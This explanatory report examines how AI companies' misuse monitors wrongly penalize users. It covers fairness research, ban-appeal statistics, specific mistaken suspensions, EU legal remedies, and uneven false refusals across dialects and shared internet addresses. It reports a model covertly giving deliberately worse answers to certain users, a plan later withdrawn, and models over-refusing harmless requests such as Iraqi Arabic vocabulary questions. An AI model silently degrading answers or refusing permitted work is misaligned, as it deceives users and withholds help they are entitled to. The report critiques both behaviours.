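The published test closest to a misuse monitor uses data from a crowdsourcing platform. In *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, Loveland and Koutra (2024) trained models to predict which of 11,758 contributors, connected by about 519,000 links, should be banned. They compared contributors whose dominant language was English with everyone else.

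They measured statistical parity, the difference between the groups in how often the model gives the preferred prediction. They compared each graph neural network with a model that ignored links. The ordinary test used contributors whose neighborhoods were similar to those in training, and a harder test used contributors whose neighborhoods were different. The table shows each network's difference from the link-free model in percentage points. GCN, GraphSAGE and LINKX are standard designs. FairGNN and NIFTY are designed to reduce group gaps, and their figures are for versions built on GCN.

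| Network | Language gap, ordinary test | Prediction quality (F1), ordinary test | Language gap, harder test | Prediction quality (F1), harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | −2 | +6 | +7 | −3 |
| GraphSAGE | −5 | +10 | −3 | −11 |
| LINKX | +2 | +8 | +1 | −12 |
| FairGNN | −17 | +15 | −6 | −3 |
| NIFTY | −20 | −63 | −7 | −59 |

In the ordinary test, using the links improved predictions and barely changed the language gap. Only GCN, the simplest design, clearly widened the gap, and only in the harder test. The effect of graph neural networks on group gaps also varied across other datasets. When the three standard networks predicted the jobs of users of Pokec, a Slovak social network, the gender gap was 15 to 41 points smaller than without links, but when they predicted the majors of students on Facebook, it was 5 to 10 points larger.

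Neighborhoods may explain part of the difference. Loveland and Koutra rewired their networks to control how alike neighbors were. In networks where most neighbors were alike, the gap between groups was on average 8.8 points larger for people whose neighbors were mostly unlike them. An innocent user surrounded by scammers is in that position. In networks where most neighbors differed, the gap was 5.4 points smaller for people with similar neighbors. So a monitor that looks fair on average may be much less fair to people in unusual surroundings, who are also the most exposed to similarity-based enforcement.

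The crowdsourcing result has two weaknesses as evidence about wrongful bans. Statistical parity compares all predicted bans, including deserved ones, so it does not show how often innocent people in each group are flagged. The model's predictions are also apparently checked against the platform's own past decisions, so if the platform had wrongly banned people who didn't speak English, a model that copied those mistakes would count as accurate.

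Real differences between groups are hard to separate from bias. In *Towards Fair Graph Anomaly Detection*, Neo, Lee and colleagues (2024) built networks of real accounts to test how fairly software finds people who spread misinformation. They linked 9,892 Reddit users who had posted in the same forum within 24 hours of each other, and 47,712 Twitter users according to who followed whom. Political leaning, the sensitive trait, had a correlation with spreading misinformation of 0.80 on Reddit and 0.90 on Twitter, so a model could do well by guessing from politics alone. The researchers inferred both traits from the news sites each user linked to, so it is unclear how much of the correlation reflects users' conduct and how much reflects the lists of sites used to label them.

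### What the fixes cost in detection

Removing links between members of the same group is the most direct way to counter social homophily. *FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) deletes links at random during training, with a higher chance of deleting same-group links. At the strongest setting, it deletes all same-group links and keeps all the others. The paper reports a small or negligible loss of accuracy, but the task was predicting which people are connected, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would affect fraud detection.

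The two-group example shows why fraud could be different. A middle setting that keeps 25% of same-group links and 75% of cross-group links reduces the gap in flagged neighbors only from about 6.3 times to 4.9 times. The strongest setting eliminates the gap, but only because each group happens to have 500 flagged accounts. It also discards 96% of the company's links, including every link that could reveal a scam ring operating entirely within one group.

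A gentler approach keeps every link but changes its weight. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *FairGSE*, train a model to favor weights that mix the groups and spread connections more evenly. They compared it with other fairness methods on records of 30,000 credit card customers, with age as the sensitive trait. The links are artificial and join customers with similar records, so the test resembles judging people by their likeness to others.

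The paper's "positive" label covers 78% of the customers, so it almost certainly means those who paid their debts. If so, a false positive is a defaulter whom the model mistook for a reliable payer, which is equivalent to a misuser whom a monitor missed. Equal opportunity, one of the paper's fairness measures, is then the gap between age groups in how often the model wrongly suspects reliable payers. According to the paper's introduction, the FairSIN method classified nearly everyone as a defaulter, but on this reading it classified nearly everyone as reliable.

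| Method | Gap between age groups in wrongful suspicion (points) | Defaulters missed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (GCN) | 12.3 | 46.0% | 75.7% |
| FairGSE | 3.4 | 41.5% | 75.1% |
| DAB-GNN | 1.3 | 78.4% | 77.0% |
| FairGP | 0.9 | 84.7% | 78.0% |
| FairSIN | 0.4 | 99.8% | 77.9% |

With the ordinary network, reliable payers in one age group were 12 percentage points more likely to be wrongly flagged than those in the other. FairSIN almost eliminated this gap by flagging almost nobody. It missed nearly every defaulter, yet its overall accuracy rose because 78% of customers were reliable. An AI company could likewise remove the gap in wrongful flags between groups by switching off its misuse monitor, but the monitor would then catch no misuse.

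FairGSE cut the gap by almost three quarters and missed slightly fewer defaulters, though the drop in misses may be chance, since the ordinary network's miss rate varied by about 11 points from run to run. The result also rests mainly on this one dataset. In the two other datasets that Ye and colleagues tested, both drawn from Pokec, the ordinary network's gaps were already below three points, which left little room for improvement.

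Fairness penalties change what the network is trained to do. DAB-GNN limits how much its internal descriptions of the groups can differ, and on the credit data it missed 78% of defaulters. FairGNN trains against a second model that predicts each person's group, so that the network learns to rely less on that information. On the crowdsourcing data, it narrowed the language gap by 17 points and also improved predictions. NIFTY, which adjusts the network's layers and trains on altered neighborhoods, narrowed the gap by about the same amount but ruined the predictions. Because a penalty can leave predictions nearly unharmed or ruin them, a company would have to test it on its own accounts. In the harder test, FairGNN's advantage over the link-free model shrank from 17 points to 6.

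The way researchers measure fairness can also make a fix look better than it is. Oldenburg and colleagues repeated earlier work on predicting links and confirmed that a common fairness measure can miss serious gaps. The measure pools all links within groups, so it can show equal treatment even when links among women, for example, rank below links among men. Before testing the claims, the team had to correct the original code, which did not match the definitions in the original paper.

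Most of these methods require data on which group each person belongs to. *The Devil is in the Data* (2023) identifies this as a limit of earlier work and proposes a way to train fairer networks without that data. An AI company often doesn't know its users' nationality or ethnicity. Collecting or guessing these traits to make a monitor fairer would create sensitive records about millions of innocent people.

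The company in the two-group example could also check accounts at random and use only the misusers found that way as starting points. This would not require group labels or removing any links. Because the groups behave alike, these flags would be roughly proportional to group size, and the gap would largely disappear. But if 1% of accounts misuse the service, the company would have to check about 100,000 accounts to find 1,000 misusers, and the other 99,000 people whose activity it examined would have done nothing wrong.

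## How often are accounts wrongly penalized, and do appeals correct it?

No AI company is known to have published the results of a random check of its accounts, so the best public evidence about wrongful bans comes from appeals. Every six months, Anthropic reports how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it reversed on appeal. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic (2026), and the other rows come from the company's updates of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

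| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

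Some appeals probably concern bans from an earlier period, so the percentages are approximate.

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, but reversals rose about 25-fold. About 3% of appeals succeeded throughout 2025, compared with almost 11% in the latest period. Anthropic's monitor may have made more mistakes in 2026, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The company published no explanation with the figures.

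The mix of reasons for bans may also have changed. In its 2025 updates, Anthropic mentioned only its usage policy as a ground for bans. Since January 2026 it has also listed its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Users wrongly placed in an unsupported country may find it easier to prove the error than users wrongly suspected of fraud.

### Why reversals are not an error rate

In early 2026 Anthropic reversed about one ban in 270. This is not the monitor's false positive rate, which outsiders can't calculate because Anthropic doesn't publish how many innocent accounts Claude has or how many of them it banned.

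Reversals don't measure what share of the bans were wrong, either. Very different numbers of mistaken bans could lead to the same 42,000 reversals, as two invented scenarios show.

| | Few mistakes | Many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent accounts banned | 60,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Share of their owners who appeal | 70% | 8% |
| Share of those appeals that reviewers grant | 100% | 50% |
| Bans reversed | 42,000 | 42,000 |
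| Share of all 11.4 million bans that were wrong | 0.5% | 9.2% |

Both scenarios fit Anthropic's totals. An innocent person might well not appeal, since someone with a free account may find it quicker to switch to another chatbot. Reviewers may also uphold a wrongful ban if they see only the evidence that misled the monitor.

Bans on bot accounts make the reversal rate look even smaller. Fraud networks run thousands of accounts that no ordinary customer has ever used, and Anthropic does not report how many of its bans were of such accounts. If ten million of the 11.4 million were, and none of those bans were reversed, the reversal rate for the remaining bans would be 3% instead of 0.37%.

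The share of appeals that succeed has a different weakness, because it depends on how many guilty users appeal, and scammers lose nothing by trying. If fraudsters had sent Anthropic another 100,000 hopeless appeals in early 2026, the success rate would have dropped from 10.6% to 8.4%, even though the monitor would have treated innocent people the same.

Some reversals may be mistakes, since a reviewer can believe a scammer's story, and others may be second chances for people who did break a rule. To learn how many bans were wrong, a company would have to recheck a random sample of them, including those that nobody appealed. This check would still miss lighter penalties, such as delayed answers and identity checks, which Anthropic's figures do not cover.

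### Three mistaken shutdowns

Individual cases better show the harm a wrongful penalty does. In three prominent cases from 2026, an AI company restored access after a mistake, but none of the mistakes is known to have resulted from resemblance to a flagged account.

When Anthropic shut out Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, in April, Belo's staff lost their conversation histories and the connections they had set up between Claude and other software. Tom's Hardware reports that they relied on both for their daily work and could appeal only through a Google Form. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, but it is unclear whether it did so because it had found its error or because a complaint by Belo's chief executive had spread online. The OECD's incident entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*, attributes the shutdown to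 automated safeguards, but an AI system wrote the entry, so it adds little to the news reports. The trigger is still unknown and could have been one employee's prompts, a link to another customer or a malfunction.

OpenAI wrongly suspended an undisclosed number of accounts on June 5. On its status page, it blamed only "an issue." Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) preserves the timestamped updates. Five hours after OpenAI said all services had fully recovered, it was still finding more affected users. It posted its last update the next morning, almost 17 hours after the first. The suspensions also disrupted some users' subscriptions and credits. Either a software fault unrelated to users' conduct or a faulty rule for linking accounts could explain all this.

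Some users complained on OpenAI's forum that the correction had missed them, though these complaints give only the users' side. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, wrote that they had appealed at once and received an automatic rejection, while people who waited got their accounts back. A support representative disputed part of this complaint, replying that the ban had come a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it manually.

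According to both versions, support staff cannot reopen a case after a final appeal decision. This could hurt people who appeal quickly after a mass error. A reviewer who does not yet know about the error may reject the appeal, and the user then has no second chance when the company discovers it.

Haruhi968 (2026) complained in *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident* that OpenAI rejected a second appeal within seconds, too quickly for anyone to have read it. But OpenAI had already told this user that it would consider no more requests, which weakens the complaint, since the rejection may have been an automatic response to a repeat appeal. It is also unclear whether the June 25 incident involved wrongful suspensions. OpenAI's notice, preserved in Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4932* (2026), mentions a small number of wrongly canceled subscriptions but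 no wrongful suspensions.

The complaints are more useful for showing what people stand to lose. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a computer science student described being locked out of notes on experiments and long conversations about code. Haruhi968 was preparing a conference paper and had paid $200 a month for the past year. A new account would not replace the old one for users like these, even if the company allowed it.

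Of these cases, only Google's suspension of the developer Noah Dunnagan in November involved a notice that cited other accounts. Google also blamed a bot in the notice, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026), but the trigger was his long inactivity followed by a free trial. Google may have treated that pattern as typical of accounts that bots create in bulk, or it may have sent him a standard notice that did not fit his case. Either way, the notice could have led Dunnagan to base an appeal on proving he had no connection to the other accounts, when the useful evidence was an explanation of why he had been away.

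A Google ban can cut users off from more than an AI tool, because people use the same account for email, photos and signing in to other services. Dunnagan was fortunate because, as Sharma reports, the disabled account was a secondary one, millions of people saw his post, and Google restored access within a day after an employee publicly promised to fix the problem. Another developer, Ed Andersen, complained that Google had frozen his payments account when he tried to buy fried chicken, and that the freeze had spread to his advertising income and YouTube earnings.

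Google responded by letting more people unlock suspended accounts with a text message. It also changed the terms of Antigravity, the AI coding tool Dunnagan had been trying to use. According to Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, users who break Antigravity's rules will now lose access only to that tool. The text message option might have helped Dunnagan, but the new terms would not have, since Google said his suspension had nothing to do with his use of AI.

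Belo and Dunnagan both regained access within about a day, but their cases are a poor guide to how long appeals normally take. The public heard about them because the two users' posts spread widely, and that publicity may have led the companies to act faster.

### Penalties that users cannot see

People who lose an account at least know they have something to appeal, but in June 2026 Anthropic introduced a penalty that it did not intend users to notice. It planned to weaken Claude Fable 5's answers to requests for help developing the most advanced AI models, such as help building the systems that train them.

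Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page report on its abilities and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage. Anthropic could rewrite the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal calculations while it answered, or make small changes to the model itself. The user would still get an answer from Fable 5, but it would be deliberately worse. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

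On a service that handled a billion requests, 0.03% would be 300,000. That figure includes both requests Anthropic wanted to hinder and requests it misjudged, so it does not measure how often the safeguard was wrong. For example, the safeguard could have misclassified requests from a student training a small model for a course as a rival's work.

AI researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologized the day after the release, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". The revised *System Card* (2026) describes a visible safeguard instead. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, and the user learns which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude receive a reason for the refusal.

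Anthropic defended the hidden version by claiming that secrecy would protect innocent users. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly". Someone who can see a block can reword the request until it gets through, so the company has to block a wide margin of harmless requests around the forbidden ones. If attackers cannot tell when they have been caught, they cannot use this trial and error, and the company needs a smaller margin.

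The argument is plausible, and Anthropic warned of more false positives when it made the safeguard visible. In the revised system card, the company says it put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner and would improve precision later. But there was no public evidence that the hidden version made few mistakes.

Fable 5's biology safeguard, which was visible from the start, followed a similar course. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. By August it had rewritten the rules and retrained the software, which cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. But Anthropic said it started so broadly because of the danger of biological weapons, so we can't tell from this case how much of the excess blocking came from making the safeguard visible.

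Secrecy also makes each remaining mistake harder to correct. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the blogger mkotlikov points out that a user can work around a visible refusal but cannot detect a silent one. A researcher who receives subtly worse code may blame her own method and abandon a good idea. People also do not report errors they cannot see, so the company cannot tell from a low number of complaints whether the safeguard was accurate or well hidden.

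The Fable 5 safeguards acted on the content of users' requests, not on whether their accounts resembled flagged ones. But if a company secretly weakened its answers to accounts linked to a flagged one, innocent users among them would not know to appeal, so its appeal figures would not include them.

### What European law offers

Users in the European Union have some legal rights that do not depend on a company's goodwill or on publicity. Most come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also limits decisions that software makes alone.

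| Right | Who must provide it | Main gap for a banned AI user |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons for a restriction (DSA) | Hosting services, which store information for their users | Companies need not explain action against deceptive bulk advertising |
| Free internal complaint (DSA) | Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public | Private chats probably fall outside |
| Review by an independent body (DSA) | Online platforms | The result does not bind the company |
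| Human review of an automated decision (GDPR) | Companies that handle the personal data of people in the EU | The decision must be fully automated and have serious effects |

Under the DSA, a statement of reasons must describe the facts behind the decision, the rule the user allegedly broke and any use of automation. An online platform must also give users at least six months to complain, and it cannot rely on software alone to decide complaints. Small companies are generally exempt from the rules for online platforms, so a user of a small AI startup's product may have fewer rights than a user of Claude.

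According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. That is almost three times the share of appeals to Anthropic that succeeded in early 2026. But the EU figure includes decisions about single posts as well as accounts, so the difference does not show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes or judges appeals more harshly.

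It is less clear how much of an AI chatbot the DSA covers. A private conversation does not reach the public, although a shared conversation or a public custom chatbot might. Anthropic accepts in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that the law covers "some aspects" of Claude.ai, but the report's overview does not list them.

OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026. This is more than four times the 45 million at which the EU can place a search engine under stricter duties, such as assessing the risks it creates for society. Those duties would not by themselves give a banned user the right to an internal complaint or an outside review, which the law grants to users of online platforms.

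The DSA's rights to reasons and to complain may not always cover similarity-based enforcement. They apply when a company acts because information the user provided is illegal or breaks its terms, and a company might argue that sharing a payment card with a scammer is not information of that kind. The right to reasons also has an exception for deceptive bulk advertising, so an innocent person whom a company mistakes for a member of a spam network may receive no reasons and have no way to see the mistake.

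The GDPR can cover private chats because its scope does not depend on whether a service is public. It generally forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorizes it or the person has explicitly agreed. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

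A casual user who loses access to a chatbot may not meet the test of a serious effect, though a freelance translator who loses her main working tool has a better argument. The restriction does not apply if an employee takes a real part in the decision, even if the employee nearly always agrees with the software. The GDPR also protects only individuals, so a company like Belo could not use it to recover its own account.

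### What happened when outsiders reviewed suspensions

On social media, a comparable system, outside review can fail for lack of evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, reviews disputes between EU users and six services, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. It does not cover AI chatbots.

Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025. Between then and March 2026, users sent it more than 14,000 requests, according to its *Transparency Report*. More than 5,000 fell within its remit, but it decided fewer than 150 after seeing the relevant content. It disagreed with the platform in 35% of those cases.

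For each eligible suspension, the centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. It usually receives nothing useful. Some platforms reply that they cannot find the post, and some send other material, such as the user's profile description. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases.

If the content does not arrive within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favor by default. The platform does not have to comply, so a user can win and remain banned, and the centre often never learns whether the platform complied. Across all types of dispute, the centre took an average of 65 days to decide, compared with the 15 hours that Belo waited.

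Most of the eligible suspensions were for supposed violations of the platforms' rules on accounts, and fewer were for nudity or fraud. Rules on accounts can cover fake profiles and banned users who return. Some of these suspensions may therefore have been based on links or patterns, with no offending post to send. The centre does not offer this explanation, and it criticizes the platforms for failing to cooperate.

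The 35% figure is a weak guide to how often platforms wrongly suspend people. The platforms decided which evidence to hand over and may have done so mainly when a post clearly broke the rules, in which case the thousands of undecided cases could contain a higher share of mistakes. But people who felt wronged were presumably more likely to complain, which would push the figure above the error rate for all suspensions.

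### Why a link is harder to contest than a prompt

The translator in the shared office could contest a ban over the scam emails by sending the police file and a letter from her client. If the ban were based on her internet address, the important evidence would be in the scammer's account, and the company could not show it to her without exposing that person's conversations. The GDPR lets people request a copy of their own data, but the copy must not harm the rights of others.

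A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in her conversations might still not clear her, because members of a coordinated group can look harmless individually.

A passport could help if the company thinks she is a banned user who has returned, because it could show that she and the scammer are different people. It would not rule out that they are working together.

The company could make this easier by telling her what kind of link it found. If she knew the problem was her internet address, she could send the lease for her desk and explain who else uses the connection. The same information could also help the scammer avoid detection. Anthropic has already announced that it compares internet addresses, payment methods and timing, so a notice would reveal only which of these had mattered in one case. But a scammer with many accounts could compare the notices and work out which signal to change first.

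A mistake about one account can also spread to others. In the earlier example, the company suspected Ben because he shared a payment card with Ana. If Ana appeals and the company clears her, its reason for suspecting Ben disappears. But a company that handles appeals one at a time will not restore Ben's account unless it also rechecks everyone linked to Ana. Ben is unlikely to ask for this because he does not know that her account contributed to his ban.

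## Do the errors fall more heavily on some groups?

No AI company is known to have published how often it wrongly penalizes accounts, broken down by language, country or protected trait. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* gives appeals and reversals only as totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether an Arabic speaker is more likely than an English speaker to lose an account by mistake.

The closest published figures are about model refusals, which harm a user far less than a ban does. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that on Claude.ai the model refused 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The test covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but Anthropic pooled the results. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests, the error rate in one language could have been 2.4% while the other six had no errors. For an earlier model,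 Claude Mythos Preview, a summary by hugobowne reports minimal differences between the same seven languages. That comparison used harmful requests, so it covers misuse the model failed to refuse, and the refusal rate for harmless requests could still have differed between languages.

Companies mention language when describing accounts they have banned. OpenAI's *Tort Report* (2024) covers a small number of accounts whose users worked mainly in Vietnamese and drafted abusive complaints against independent media. Counting such mentions would show which campaigns investigators had found, but not how often innocent Vietnamese speakers lose their accounts.

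### How a neutral signal can disadvantage a group

A company can treat ethnic groups differently without knowing anyone's ethnicity, because other features can stand in for it. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the example of a pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers. The rule mostly disadvantaged women, because more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain in 2012 were women.

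Proxy discrimination means disadvantaging a protected group through a feature that is predictive because it correlates with membership of that group. Holstege and colleagues use a looser definition, which only requires that a set of features act as a proxy for the protected trait. Almost every signal correlates with some group, so the stricter definition, which depends on why a signal predicts misuse, is more useful for judging a misuse monitor.

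Suppose a service has 900,000 users in group A, of whom 0.1% misuse it, and 100,000 in group B, of whom 0.5% do. A certain cheap phone belongs to 80% of group B and 5% of group A. Within each group, the phone's owners are as likely to misuse the service as non-owners.

| | Own the phone | Do not own the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse rate in group A | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Misuse rate in group B | 0.5% | 0.5% |
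| Misuse rate among all users | 0.36% | 0.11% |

Phone owners appear more than three times as risky in the bottom row only because owning the phone indicates which group a person probably belongs to. If the company runs extra checks on every owner, it will check 80% of the innocent people in group B and 5% of those in group A. Sharing a payment card with a known scammer provides information beyond group membership if it predicts misuse within both groups, even when one group shares cards more often.

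The difference in misuse rates between the groups could itself be an illusion if the company has searched group B's accounts more thoroughly.

Errors can also fall unevenly without any such proxy. A monitor may simply misunderstand one group's language, or one group may have to share its internet addresses with more strangers. Each explanation would leave different evidence:

| Explanation | What a careful check would find |
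|---|---|
| Proxy discrimination | The signal predicts misuse among all users, but not among users who belong to the same group |
| Real difference in conduct | A random check of accounts finds more misuse in one group |
| Heavier past scrutiny | The company's records show a larger difference between the groups than a random check does |
| Misunderstanding | People who know the language judge the flagged text to be harmless |
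| Crowding | Innocent people in one group share the signal with many more strangers |

Several of these can be true at once. In the phone example, the proxy works because the groups really do differ in conduct. A company may regard that difference as a justification, but it still suspects an innocent phone owner in group B because of what other members of the group have done.

### Do AI filters treat languages and dialects differently?

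The clearest documented error on an AI platform involves everyday words in Iraqi Arabic. In *Mizan*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), who belong to a team building language technology for the Iraqi government, gave 27 models the same 190 automatically scored questions. Claude Fable 5 refused seven, all in the Iraqi part of the test. These were about such things as the words for "now", "good", "children" and "tea house". Anthropic's system categorized the refusals as "cyber" and cited restrictions on harmful hacking content.

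Fable 5 refused the same seven questions in three separate runs, so the refusals were not a temporary fault. None of the other 26 models refused any questions. Two of them were Claude models without Fable 5's additional safeguards, which suggests that those safeguards caused the refusals.

Fable 5 refused six of 50 comprehension questions in Iraqi Arabic and none of 20 in standard Arabic. This difference is fairly weak evidence that the dialect contributed to the refusals, because six refusals distributed at random among the 70 questions would all fall in the Iraqi part about one time in eight. The content of the questions is better evidence, since asking what people call a tea house has nothing to do with hacking.

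This is therefore a case of misunderstanding, which we can recognize without knowing how often Iraqis misuse Claude. The cause is less clear. Alseelawi and Aljumaily think safety training left out the dialect, so ordinary words looked abnormal. Spelling may also have contributed, because Iraqi Arabic has no standard spelling and the test used some letters derived from Persian. A filter could misclassify unusual spelling as an attempt to disguise a request.

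It is not known whether these false "cyber" refusals count against an account. If they count toward Anthropic's warning thresholds for business customers, an app that teaches Iraqi Arabic could come under suspicion for its vocabulary lessons.

Other experiments do not show a consistent penalty for dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared users who stated their identity with users whose dialect only implied it. Stating a Black identity raised the chance of a refusal, but writing in African American English removed almost all of that penalty, leaving 0.6 percentage points. Writing in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, lowered the chance of a refusal by an estimated 3.5 points. For political prompts, the refusal risk fell from 8.2% to practically zero when the instruction was in dialect.

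People who speak a dialect may not benefit when a model refuses fewer prompts written in it. *Dialect vs Demographics* interprets the drop in refusals as a collapse of the model's safeguards. *AfriGuard* (2026) similarly found that models seldom refused harmful prompts in most of the African languages tested, but refused more of the same prompts when they were translated into English. The models generally refused few safe prompts. A misuse monitor with this weakness would wrongly flag few speakers of Hausa or Yoruba, but it would also miss more of the scams that target them.

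Results also differ widely between models. *IndicSafe* (2026) measured how often models refused harmless prompts in South Asian languages. One small Mistral model refused 61.6% of the Punjabi prompts, Qwen and Llama models refused about 22% to 33% in most languages, and Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused the fewest. Most of these models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current products, but they show that a result for one model and one language can't be assumed to hold for others.

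Reducing the overall number of errors can still leave one group worse off than another. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports on a task in which models judged people's character from their tweets. When Llama 3.1 8B saw standard and African American English together, it refused 11% of prompts in each dialect. After training meant to make it fairer, it refused 2.85% of the standard English prompts and 5.46% of the African American English ones, so both groups got more answers but the refusal rates were no longer equal. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 refused almost nothing in either dialect.

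The topic people write about can affect false alarms as much as their writing style. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful text without the hate, a legitimate task. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the texts in one collection and 32.5% in another that named social groups much more often. The paper suggests that group names made the texts seem more harmful. If so, a volunteer moderating a forum for a religious minority could trigger more false alarms than one moderating a gardening forum. The collections differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the names were the cause.

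Country names can have a similar effect. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested requests for flyers and poems that criticized governments. Widely used models from five companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were significantly less likely to criticize governments that restrict free expression. The test varied the country in the request, not the user's nationality. But people from a country are presumably more likely than others to ask for a flyer about its government, so exiles from repressive states may be refused more often than people who criticize a democracy.

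Occupation can expose people to errors in the same way, although discrimination law usually does not protect it. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a recruiter reported losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in résumés from applicants for jobs in offensive security, which involves attacking a client's systems to find weaknesses. The recruiter said OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard message. This is only the recruiter's side of the story, and one case cannot show how often recruiters lose accounts, but it does show how a job can fill an innocent person's conversations with the vocabulary of attackers.

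### Who has to share an internet address?

The data on shared internet addresses is better, though it comes from a system comparable to AI misuse monitors and concerns a lighter penalty. Many internet providers use carrier-grade NAT, which puts hundreds or even thousands of customers behind one public address. The customers do not choose this and usually do not know about it.

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks, compared shared IP addresses with ordinary ones. *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed) reports that websites using Cloudflare rate limited shared addresses three times as often, meaning that they blocked or slowed requests from an address after it had sent too many. Automated traffic does not explain the difference. At the median address, bots sent 4.8% of requests if the address was shared and 4.7% if it was not. The average was 7% for shared addresses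 and 13.1% for the others.

The more likely cause is the volume of requests. Shared addresses send about 16 times as many as other addresses, according to slides from the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025). A request limit that suits one household will block a whole neighborhood that shares an address. Giotsas and Fayed found that the bias came from rules that Cloudflare's customers set for their websites, not from Cloudflare's own bot detection.

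The people affected are concentrated in poorer regions because of how internet addresses were allocated. The older address system, still widely used, has only 4.3 billion addresses, and organizations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks decades ago. Much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia now depends on sharing addresses. Each shared address in Africa also appears to serve more people than elsewhere. Brazil, India and the United States have the most shared addresses in total.

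Giotsas and Fayed did not publish rate-limiting figures by country, so the regional disadvantage is inferred from separate findings that shared addresses get throttled more and that some regions have more of them. The inference is reasonable, but websites in Nairobi may set more generous limits for local visitors than websites in New York do.

An AI company could avoid the volume problem by counting requests per account, since its users log in. But innocent users are still at risk if the company treats a shared IP address as evidence that accounts are linked. Suppose that one in 1,000 users misuses a chatbot, that the monitor flags all of them and nobody else, and that the company then suspends everyone who shares an address with a flagged account. An innocent person who shares an address with two relatives has a 0.2% chance of being suspended, while one who shares an address with 999 strangers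 has a 63% chance.

These two people behave identically, as do their neighbors, past scrutiny plays no part, and the monitor's original flags are all correct. The more than 300-fold difference comes entirely from crowding. This would not meet the strict test for proxy discrimination, because the address does not predict misuse by revealing anyone's nationality, but the burden would still fall mainly on users in particular countries.

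A fairly simple remedy is for companies to detect shared addresses and give an address less weight when a thousand people use it. Cloudflare trained a model to recognize shared addresses, and it classified 98% of addresses correctly in a test.

### How three neutral criteria singled out migrants' children

The fullest account of a proxy in use comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents, and some students claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a simple formula to decide whom to investigate. The process resembled misuse monitoring in its steps: a score, selection by staff, a penalty and an appeal. Unlike similarity-based enforcement, the formula judged students by their likeness to a profile, not by their links to people DUO had already caught.

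The formula gave each student between 0 and 180 points for three characteristics. Students scored higher if they were in vocational education, were young, or lived close to their parents. DUO's staff then worked through the students in order of risk and chose some for a home visit. Students whom DUO judged to be living at home had to repay money and could also be fined.

Ethnicity was not in the formula, and no one at DUO appears to have checked whether the formula affected ethnic groups differently. According to lawyers cited in 2023 news reports, nearly all the students they had defended against DUO had a migration background. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organization that DUO then hired to investigate, gives the figure as 367 out of 376.

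That figure was not conclusive, because students who hire a lawyer may differ from the rest. DUO had no records of students' origins, so it asked the national statistics office to match its students to population data on where they and their parents were born. The office returned only totals for groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld totals for groups of fewer than ten. DUO and the auditors therefore never learned any individual's origin.

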